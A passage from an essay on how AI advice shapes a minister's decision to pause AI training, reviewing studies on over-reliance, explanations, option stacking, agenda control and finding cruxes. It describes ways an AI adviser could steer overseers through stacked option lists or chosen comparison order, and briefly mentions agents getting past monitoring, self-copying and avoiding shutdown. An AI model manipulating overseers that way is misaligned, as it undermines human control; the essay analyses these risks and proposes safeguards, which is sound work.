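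The shift may not have been harmful. Benk and Miller estimate that people without AI had a c of 1.16, which is very cautious about raising an alarm. At that threshold, an inspector with a d′ of 1 would halt only about 25 of the 100 dangerous models and 5 of the safe ones. With c lower by 0.34, the inspector would halt about 37 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and make fewer mistakes overall. The shift would be harmful only if halting a safe model were more than about 2.7 times as bad as missing a dangerous one. That is plausible in criminal investigations, where a false alarm can mean accusing an innocent person, but it seems less so when a false alarm only briefly delays an AI model.

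The better objection is that nobody chose to move the threshold. The threshold depends on how many safe models it is worth halting to stop a dangerous one, which is a value judgment, so a display that changes the threshold also changes that judgment. Nobody chose the starting threshold deliberately either, since people without AI had only their own caution to go on. A minister could avoid both problems by deciding, before she asks the AI anything, how much evidence she would require for a pause.

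### When explanations make people follow the AI

In Benk and Miller's experiment, adding an explanation to the recommendation moved people's thresholds further. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a similar effect with real applications. In their experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for social projects, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some also saw a written explanation. The explanations increased agreement with the AI by 19 per cent, mainly when it recommended rejection.

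People with AI help screened better than people without it, but explanations brought no further improvement. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that explanations raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues found that persuasive, consistent writing accounted for the extra agreement. They also found signs that explanations led people to reject unconventional projects with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that a newer version describes the explanations as suppressing "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. Much of the pause decision is also subjective.

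Lane and colleagues counted a rejection as a mistake if an independent panel of experts would have passed the project. The panel could have been wrong, and this weakness would be worse in AI governance. But the study judged all three groups of evaluators against the same panel, so any errors it made don't explain why written reasons made evaluators agree more with the AI.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find mistakes more easily when AI advice is split into its parts. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI, a version of GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Within each half, some participants got written explanations and others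 did not, which made four groups.

People who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice more often (74.7 per cent of the time against 69.8) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent against 41.9). The verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed, because people took agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Disagreement did not make people more critical. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right.

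Agreement between separate sources is often informative outside the experiment, but the three verdicts all came from the same model. A chatbot that tells the minister "the security analysis and the economic analysis both favour audits" may be giving the same opinion twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate parts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the AI's reliability.

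Explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16 per cent in this experiment, but people did not become better at spotting wrong advice. They followed the AI more often, and it was right three times in four. The group with both the separate verdicts and the explanations did best, at 66.9 per cent, but every group would have done better by accepting all the AI's verdicts.

### People and AI together

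Experiments on other tasks show the same gap. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger on tasks of choosing between set options (g = −0.27). The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

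The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
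| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This matches the problem in the previous section, where a minister who was right six times in ten gained from overruling a more accurate adviser only if she could tell when it was wrong.

Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern held, with people using AI doing better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (a loss of 0.35). The estimate of the loss is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested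 the AI on its own.

This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This may be because explanations make people follow the AI more, as the used-car experiment suggests, which helps when the AI is better than they are. The link could also reflect other features of those studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. They also warn that their AI agents may have made mistakes that their small checks missed.

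The analyses support following the AI on tasks where researchers have measured that it does better than people, but nobody has made that comparison for training pauses. They also suggest that giving a minister the final say won't by itself combine her strengths with the AI's. AutoAnalysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task. For the pause decision, the AI might collect evidence on what a pause would cost, while the minister weighs that cost against the risk.

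### Deciding first and seeing the advice later

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The evidence for it is mostly from before 2025. Le and colleagues list four versions from earlier research:

- The person sees the AI's answer only on request.
- The person decides first, then sees the AI's answer and can change their mind.
- The person waits 30 seconds for the answer.
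- The person sees the AI's explanation but never its answer.

Miller reports that in experiments Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. It had no significant effect on overall performance, and participants liked it least. That makes his audience's preference for Prudence a less convincing guide to what people will use.

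Deciding first can also make people rely too little on AI advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. This may be a serious problem in radiology, where researchers can measure an AI's accuracy, but it is less clearly a problem in the pause decision.

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation. The person still gets evidence about the AI's preferred option and little help with the others. To avoid this, a minister could combine the two approaches by writing down her own choice and reasons, then asking the AI for evidence for and against each option, and reading its recommendation last. None of these experiments tested that order.

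Her first answer might become an anchor too, especially if she announces it. She could instead privately write down her estimate of p, the chance of a disaster if training continues, and how high p would have to be for her to order a pause. Private estimates are easier to revise than a public position, and she could later use them to see whether the AI had changed her view of the facts or only her willingness to act on them.

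## Lists of options and how they can steer the choice

A minister who doesn't want an AI's recommendation can ask it for an options paper, which sets out several courses of action with their consequences and leaves the choice open. For the pause decision, the paper might list what a pause, audits and pledges would each cost and what is known about how much each would lower the chance of a disaster.

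A minister who chooses from a list of options may not keep the whole judgment, because whoever wrote the list decided what to put on it, in what order and in which words. Each of those decisions can push her towards one option.

### The honest broker

The usual defence of options papers comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. Pielke, in *SERIES*, an online introduction to his book *The Honest Broker*, describes four roles that experts can take in politics. Applied to the pause decision, they look like this:

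- The pure scientist publishes research on AI agents and stays out of the decision.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions from the minister, such as how many agents took part in a break-in.
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option: "choose audit".
- The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies the options or adds to them, for example by pointing out that the list leaves out government review.

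*Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Pielke's fuller definition of an honest broker, in which the decision-maker narrows the choice based on "his or her own preferences and values". An honest broker therefore leaves the value judgments to the minister, unlike an adviser who recommends one option.

Pielke thinks advocacy is healthy in a democracy as long as it is open. He objects to what he calls the stealth issue advocate, who promotes one policy while claiming only to report the science. Such a person can easily use a list of options to hide their advocacy.

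Roger Pielke Jr. compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists people's options without recommending one. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a travel website also chooses which flights to show first. Similarly, a reviewer in American Scientist thinks "guided democracy" would be a better name for the theory of democracy behind the role, in which experts clarify the choices for those who decide.

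Pielke doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated issue, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He recommends committees instead. A single chatbot is closer to one person than to a committee, even if a minister asks it the same question many times.

### Doctors with one recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found no sign that doctors decide better with a list of options than with a single recommendation. If lists protect judgment, they should improve decisions in this way, at least when the adviser is often wrong.

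Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. For each patient, the AI system in the study finds the 100 most similar past cases, calculates the death rate under each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original doctors had done, but not in complex cases, such as when a patient had many abnormal readings.

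The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor chose from a grid of 14 to 16 treatments. One randomly chosen case came without AI advice. On the others, each doctor saw the advice in one of three formats: a recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that patient.

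| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did best. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the lists to help, because a list is more likely to contain something right and leaves doctors more room for their own assessment. Doctors with the recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over those who saw options to consider could be chance, and no format differed significantly from working unaided. A supplementary analysis did find that doctors did better with the recommendation than unaided, after adjusting for the quality of the advice and counting good treatments as well as the best ones.

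The recommendations were poor, so the doctors who saw them must not have simply followed them. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a behaviour they call "advice adaptation", in which a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation looks at the patient again, then moves part of the way towards the advice. For instance, many doctors accepted the AI's advice on fluids but changed its advice on vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8 per cent of doctors chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid, compared with 25.5 per cent of unaided doctors. When it was good, 21.3 per cent did so, compared with 48.7 per cent of unaided doctors. The difference between these shifts was statistically significant, so the doctors were adjusting the advice selectively.

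Doctors who saw a list of options to consider behaved differently from those who saw a recommendation. They had more information, because their list always included the treatment recommended to the other group. They picked a listed treatment 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for unaided doctors, and the increase was not significantly different when the list was poor. Some found the lists confusing, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

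The experiment is good evidence that less prescriptive advice doesn't necessarily protect judgment, but it is weaker evidence that a recommendation is better than a list.

The researchers added the analysis of adaptation once they had the data, so their explanation came after the result. Adapting also helped only because the best treatments were usually close to the bad recommendations, which may have been luck with six cases. A doctor who moves halfway towards advice that is wrong in every respect ends up with a worse plan.

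All the doctors could also see the full grid of treatments, so the group that did best had a complete list of options as well as a recommendation. A minister who hears only "choose audit" has no such list. The study compared ways of drawing attention to part of a list, and did not compare having a list with getting a recommendation alone.

78 per cent of the doctors rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. A minister can adapt advice too, for example by cutting a six-month pause to three months or limiting it to models that can break into secure networks. But she has never managed a training pause, so she may not know which changes would improve it.

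### Two answers from a chatbot

People without expertise seem to get less from a list. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed members of the public the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most likely, with a brief explanation of each. The questions covered knowledge, long documents and detecting deception, and the researchers tested this help on 122 of those the model was least confident about.

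The two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent on its own. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. So people mostly gained by adopting the AI's correct answers. They also tended to fix on whichever answer came first and discount the other, even when the other was right. For these readers, a list of two answers therefore worked much like a single recommendation.

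### Option stacking

Option stacking means choosing, wording or ordering options so that one looks like the only sensible choice. Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to President Nixon, described a classic version in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Special Section*. He writes that government departments would rather give a president one policy than a range. When they have to offer options, they present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". Because the preferred option is in the middle, he says, a president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always choosing Option Two.

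Kissinger was not neutral, because his office competed with the departments for influence. But he also saw problems with giving the president a single recommendation. Under Eisenhower, he writes, formal procedures left the president with one agreed course to approve or reject, and no workable alternative if he rejected it.

An adviser who wanted the minister to choose audits could stack the pause decision in at least seven ways.

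- Extreme neighbours: the list offers a permanent worldwide ban on AI training, outside audits, or the repeal of every AI law. Audits look moderate because the adviser chose what to put on either side of them.
- A decoy: the adviser adds an option that is clearly worse than audits, so that audits look good beside it.
- A missing status quo: the list gives no entry for keeping the present rules, so the minister can't see what audits would add to them.
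- Splitting and lumping: the list has separate entries for audits by a regulator, by accountants and by universities, but one entry for every kind of pause.
- Uneven detail: audits get two pages, with a budget and a start date, while the pause gets one line about lost growth.
- Order: audits come first, or come last after the adviser has found fault with everything else.
- Loaded names: a pause becomes a "shutdown", while inspections become "independent assurance".

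Adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, can change which of the original options people choose. Suppose a minister is choosing between a pause in AI development, which costs 10 units and cuts the chance of a disaster by half, and audits by a regulator, which cost 4 and cut it by a quarter. The choice is hard because the pause does more and the audits cost less. An adviser then adds audits by firms that the AI companies pay, which cost 5 and cut the chance by a fifth. This option is worse than regulator audits on both counts, though still cheaper than a pause. No one should choose it, and it gives the minister no new information about the other two. Yet people given a decoy like this tend to shift towards the option that beats it on both counts, which here is regulator audits. Researchers have also tested whether AI help can protect people from this effect.

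Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested splitting in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, giving 402 American physicians two cases in which to keep the present plan or switch. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert named one such drug, 30.5 per cent of the doctors switched, compared with 56.4 per cent when it named two or more. Over both cases, the share choosing an alternative rose from 44.0 to 62.1 per cent.

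The doctors weren't simply choosing at random, which would have produced 67 per cent with two alternatives, 75 per cent with three and 80 per cent with four. The actual figures were 55.2, 58.8 and 55.2 per cent. Altinger and colleagues suggest that listing several drugs of one type may implicitly recommend that type. They also cite an experiment in which doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these were grouped on one line and each preferred treatment had its own line.

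The result contradicts an older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second drug made doctors more likely to keep their original plan. The newer trial was larger and used two cases instead of one. But since two careful experiments found opposite effects, nobody can reliably predict how a longer list will affect a minister's choice.

Outside experiments, advisers also use lists to steer choices. *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health-care encounters*, a review of research on recorded consultations, describes a psychiatrist who announced three choices, dismissed two of them and then produced the third. In another study, doctors in six of 15 intensive care cases either left options out or made their own preference plain. Stacking a list doesn't require bad intent. These doctors may well have believed they were helping, and a chatbot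 could produce a stacked list without anyone planning it.

### Who sets the order of comparison

An adviser can steer a group without hiding or distorting any option, by deciding which ones it compares and when. This power is called agenda control. Suppose that the minister leaves the pause decision to three officials, who rank the options as follows:

- Ford: pause, audit, pledge
- Green: audit, pledge, pause
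- Hill: pledge, pause, audit

Ford, Green and Hill vote on two options at a time, then vote between the winner and the third option. Pause beats audit with the votes of Ford and Hill, audit beats pledge with the votes of Ford and Green, and pledge beats pause with the votes of Green and Hill. The majority's preferences are circular, although each official's own ranking is consistent.

| First vote | Winner | Option that joins last | Final choice |
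|---|---|---|---|
| Pause against audit | Pause | Pledge | Pledge |
| Audit against pledge | Audit | Pause | Pause |
| Pledge against pause | Pledge | Audit | Audit |

Whichever option joins last wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any result by holding the right option back.

Officials can resist by looking ahead. If pledge is due to join last, Ford can see that a first-round win for pause will lead to a final win for pledge, his least favourite. He should vote for audit instead, which will then win both rounds. But a chair who expects this can still get pledge by having pause join last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a body of theory in which strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power, but argues that the reduction is smaller under the more varied agendas that legislatures actually use.

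The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how far agenda control can go in principle, first in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) and then with a more general theorem in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The theorem covers policies with more than one dimension, such as the length of a pause and the number of audits a year. For almost any two such policies, a series of majority votes can lead from one to the other, with each proposal beating the one before. The conditions are weak. People's preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy never causes a sudden jump in how much they like it, and no two people's preferences may coincide locally. McKelvey points out that the series can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

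Three voters are enough to show how a list of options can steer a choice. Suppose Ford wants a 4-month pause and 4 audits a year, Green wants 12 months and 4 audits, and Hill wants 4 months and 12 audits. Each prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of months against audits. They start with a compromise of a 6-month pause and 6 audits a year.

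| Package | Ford's distance | Green's distance | Hill's distance | Who prefers it to the package before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 6 audits | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | (start) |
| 9 months, 9 audits | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Green and Hill |
| 9 months, no audits | 6.4 | 5.0 | 13.0 | Ford and Green |
| No pause, no audits | 5.7 | 12.6 | 12.6 | Ford and Hill |

A majority supports every step, but all three officials end up twice as far from what they want as they were at the start. They would all vote to go back to the compromise if anyone proposed it, so the chair needs the power to stop the voting as well as to choose the proposals.

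The theorem shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that real committees often follow one. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the group's preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. That limits the damage, but whoever sets the agenda can still steer the vote between moderate options such as the minister's three.

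*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes the best-known practical test, which began in a large flying club that both researchers belonged to. The club had to decide at one meeting, by majority vote, which aircraft its fleet should contain. Members disagreed strongly over a few hundred possible fleets, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. Their later experiments indicated that the club's decision was not due to chance. They claimed only that control of the agenda seems enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

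In the process they studied, people voted between sets of options. A meeting on the pause decision can work this way too, because its opening question divides the options into sets. Suppose that Ford, Green and Hill, with their original rankings, each vote for the set that contains their favourite:

- "Should training continue?" Green and Hill say yes, which removes the pause. Audit then beats pledge.
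- "Should the government compel the companies to do anything?" Ford and Green say yes, which removes the pledges. Pause then beats audit.
- "Should the government send in inspectors?" Ford and Hill say no, which removes the audits. Pledge then beats pause.

All three are reasonable ways to open a meeting, and the officials would not see any of them as a trick. A committee also cannot count on its members to object. Plott and Merlob found in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* that a designer who controlled subcommittees, chairs and voting rules could steer a group's decision while participants thought the procedure was fair. Fischbacher and Schudy found in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, that chairs who arranged the agenda in their own favour were punished only weakly.

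A minister who decides alone is safe from this if she has a settled ranking, because her favourite wins in any order. But if she has three criteria that rank the options as Ford, Green and Hill do, and she picks whichever of two options wins on more criteria, her choices will form the same cycle. A chatbot that asks her to compare two options at a time then controls her agenda. It can also choose each comparison after hearing her last answer, which the writer of a printed options paper can't do.

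### What AI systems leave out

There is little direct evidence on whether language models consistently omit, order or frame policy options in particular ways. However, the studies of doctors and online volunteers include two cases of AI systems that left out the same kind of thing every time.

The sepsis system could never suggest a conditional treatment, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. The doctors' grid included between two and four such treatments, but none were among the 12 the system could compare. The doctors' expertise seems to have helped, because for one patient the share of doctors choosing a conditional treatment was 24 percentage points higher among those who had seen the AI's recommendation.

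In the other case, Xu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, so that people could answer those on which the model was unsure. Some of the original questions asked whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. For these, the model produced sub-questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. People who worked through them did no better on any of the three sets of deception questions. GPT-5-mini is old by now, and newer models may not make this mistake, but it is worrying for AI governance, where a list may leave out the question of whether the AI is trustworthy.

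Officials could test for such habits themselves by asking a model about the pause decision 50 times in neutral words and counting how often each option appears, and in what position. If government review appeared in 4 of the 50 lists and audits came first in 41, the minister would know this before relying on any one list. The count wouldn't prove the model wrong, since a panel of experts might also put audits first. It would be more informative alongside the same count for another company's model and a list written by people.

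### Safeguards

The safeguards against stacked lists are mostly common sense and have had little testing on policy decisions. The simplest is for the minister to write down her own options before she sees anyone else's. Deciding first made some radiologists rely too little on AI advice, but listing options doesn't commit her to an answer, so this risk should be smaller. Her list will probably be short and may be naive, but she can compare it with the AI's and ask about any option that appears on only one of them.

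The minister can also get lists from independent sources. Ten lists from one chatbot are a poor substitute, because models tend to repeat their own mistakes. A model from another company is better, though it may have learned from much of the same text. People with opposed interests are better still, because an AI company, a safety campaigner and a finance ministry official would each notice if their preferred option were missing. Someone then has to merge the lists and group variants of the same policy under one heading. Otherwise the minister may favour whichever policy has the most entries, as the doctors did with anti-inflammatory drugs.

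Every list should include the status quo, described in as much detail as the other options. This takes more work than it seems, because even if the minister did nothing, training would go on and the White House accord would still commit its signatories to hiring an outside auditor. She needs to know how much auditing would already happen before she can tell what legal powers would add. The three-option list used for the pause decision leaves out the status quo.

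Asking the AI what it left out takes very little effort, but specific questions are better than a general one, which may produce only filler. The minister can ask for a shorter, a narrower and a conditional version of each option, and ask which option each affected group would put first. The AI's explanation of why it left something out may not be the real reason, so she shouldn't put much weight on it.

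Uneven detail, order and loaded names are easier to fix. One official can rewrite every option to the same length, with plain names and the same headings, though choosing the headings involves value judgments. Staff can then give different readers versions that list the options in different orders. If readers' choices vary with the order, the order is steering them. Assigning rival advocates to the options would protect better against uneven detail but would cost much more.

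A committee can guard against agenda control by voting on every pair of options before it eliminates any. This works for short lists, since three options need 3 votes, but five need 10 and ten need 45. If one option beats all the others, the order doesn't matter and the committee can adopt it. If the results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the members at least know that the outcome will depend on the procedure, and they can choose one openly before anyone knows which option it favours.

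An adviser with a preference can also just state it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest software that shows doctors its recommendation first and lets them open the other options. Ministers have less expertise to correct a bad recommendation, so showing them the full list first and the recommendation last seems safer. In either order, a stated recommendation is easier to argue with than a preference hidden in the choice and wording of the options. When a chatbot gives a minister a list and no recommendation, she can ask which option it would choose, and then check whether that option also has the longest entry or the friendliest name.

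## Finding the questions a decision turns on

Even a complete and fairly worded list of options doesn't show the minister what to find out before she chooses. In 30 days she can look into only a few questions, and many of those her advisers raise would make no difference to her decision. An AI can help by giving her a map of cruxes, the questions whose answers could change her decision.

A crux is a question whose answer would change which option the decision-maker should choose. People often mistake other things for one:

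- An uncertainty is anything the minister doesn't know. She may not know whether a pause would cost 9 units or 11, but if she would order it at either price, the exact cost isn't a crux.
- A disagreement is a question that people answer differently. Two officials may argue for days over whether the chance of a disaster is 30 or 60 per cent, when either figure would justify a pause.
- An important fact may matter a great deal and still leave nothing to find out. Everyone advising the minister accepts that a disaster would be terrible.

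A question can be a crux for one person but not for another. It can also stop being a crux once the minister has answered a different question.

### Double crux and the value of information

This use of the word "crux" comes from the rationalist community, a loose network of people, mostly online, who try to improve their own reasoning. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017) describes a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B, such that both would accept A if B were true and reject A if B were false. In Sabien's example, one person thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other doubts that uniforms would have this effect. If each would change their mind about uniforms on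 learning that the other was right about the effect, they have found a double crux.

Sabien counts this as progress even if nobody settles B, because the two now agree on what evidence would resolve their disagreement. He calls the handbook version of *Double Crux* preliminary and lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind it. According to the theorem, two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates can't keep disagreeing.

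A minister deciding alone doesn't need to share her crux with anyone, but she does need to know how much effort to spend on it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a measure for this called the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do if she learns the answer before choosing. If she would choose the same option whatever the answer, the value is zero.

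### The pause decision in numbers

In the pause decision, a disaster would be a loss of 100 units. A pause would be a loss of 10 and would halve p, the chance of a disaster if training continues. To compare only the pause with audits, suppose audits involve no loss and leave p unchanged.

1. With audits, the expected loss is 100 × p.
2. With a pause, it is 10 + 100 × 0.5 × p.
3. The pause is better when the loss it prevents, 0.5 × p × 100, is more than 10. That is the case when p is above 0.2.

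Now suppose the minister thinks that p is either 0.05 or 0.4, with equal chance.

| | Expected loss with audits | Expected loss with a pause | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.05 | 5 | 12.5 | Audit |
| p is 0.4 | 40 | 30 | Pause |
| She doesn't know which | 22.5 | 21.25 | Pause |

If she has to choose without knowing p, she orders the pause and expects to lose 21.25 units. If she could learn p first, half the time she would choose audits and lose 5 units, and the other half she would order the pause and lose 30. Her expected loss would then be 17.5 units, so learning p is worth 21.25 − 17.5 = 3.75 units. That is more than a third of the loss the pause itself would cause. All of this value comes from the case where p is 0.05, in which she would avoid a pause she would otherwise have ordered.

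By the same method, learning the exact cost of the pause is worth nothing. At a cost of 9, the expected loss with a pause is 20.25, and at 11 it is 22.25. Both are below the 22.5 she expects to lose with audits, so she orders the pause either way. The exact cost wouldn't matter even if she knew p, because the threshold for p is 0.18 at a cost of 9 and 0.22 at a cost of 11, and neither 0.05 nor 0.4 lies between them. The cost would become a crux only if she came to believe p was very close to 0.2.

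Whether a pause would halve p is a crux. If it cut p by only a quarter, the expected loss with a pause would be about 26.9 units, and she should choose audits. But if she learned that p was 0.05, this question would stop mattering, because even a pause that removed the risk would prevent only 5 units of expected loss and add 10.

Researchers who study forecasting often use a different measure, which counts how much an answer changes beliefs. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty:

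- H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)
- Value = H(belief now) − average H(belief after the answer)

Learning whether p is 0.05 or 0.4 provides about 0.14 bits by this measure. Another minister, who thinks p is either 0.3 or 0.9, would gain about 0.30 bits from learning which. But she would order the pause either way, so the answer would not help her decide. An AI that ranks questions by how much the answers would change her beliefs could therefore lead her to investigate the wrong ones.

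### Searching for cruxes on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run two projects to find cruxes about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Both measured changes in belief.

The first was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, many of them referred by the project's funder. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for questions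 whose answers would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason they changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other.

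One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent. Some popular topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, weren't strong cruxes.

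Arithmetic partly explains the low figure. A consistent forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts a person would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If a sceptic who forecasts 0.12 per cent would raise that to 10 per cent after METR reported those abilities, he can't consistently think that report more than 1.2 per cent likely, because 1.2 per cent of 10 per cent is already 0.12 per cent. The Institute says that if a single question could be expected to remove much of the disagreement, the groups would already disagree less. The 5 per cent is an average, though, and an answer that one group considers very unlikely could still change that group's forecast a lot.

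The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Research that reassured or alarmed one group might therefore have little effect on the other. All these forecasts date from 2023, so the gap may have changed.

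The second project produced conditional trees, diagrams that show how a forecast would change after each answer to a series of questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each to name events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast.

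McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The best of the 13, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best question from the websites. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters making quick estimates about very unlikely events. McCaslin and colleagues also describe the method as labour-intensive.

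The timing is a bigger problem for the minister than the low scores. Both projects looked for events that would answer questions years later, which is useful for tracking a crux over time. But she needs cruxes that somebody can investigate within 30 days, such as whether AI agents can get past the monitoring companies use today.

Her cruxes may also be easier to find than the forecasters', because she only has to know whether p is above or below 0.2, not bring two camps together on a distant catastrophe. A question that moved her estimate from 0.25 to 0.15 would be decisive even though it left her far from both camps.

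### What kind of disagreement it is

A map is more useful if it shows what kind of evidence could answer each question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The models broke each argument into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and value judgments, then compared optimists with pessimists. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled the root. Two of the minister's officials, for example, may disagree about whether p is above 0.2 only because they disagree about whether agents can copy themselves. In that case, the question to investigate is whether agents can copy themselves.

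The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Evidence could help settle the debate about existential risk, but would do less to settle the one about companions.

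The method's weakness is how much the models had to add. In 76 per cent of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated and the models inferred it. Speakers most often left out value judgments. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers, but a minister who reads such a map should still ask which premises the speakers stated and which the AI supplied.

### AI tools that build the maps

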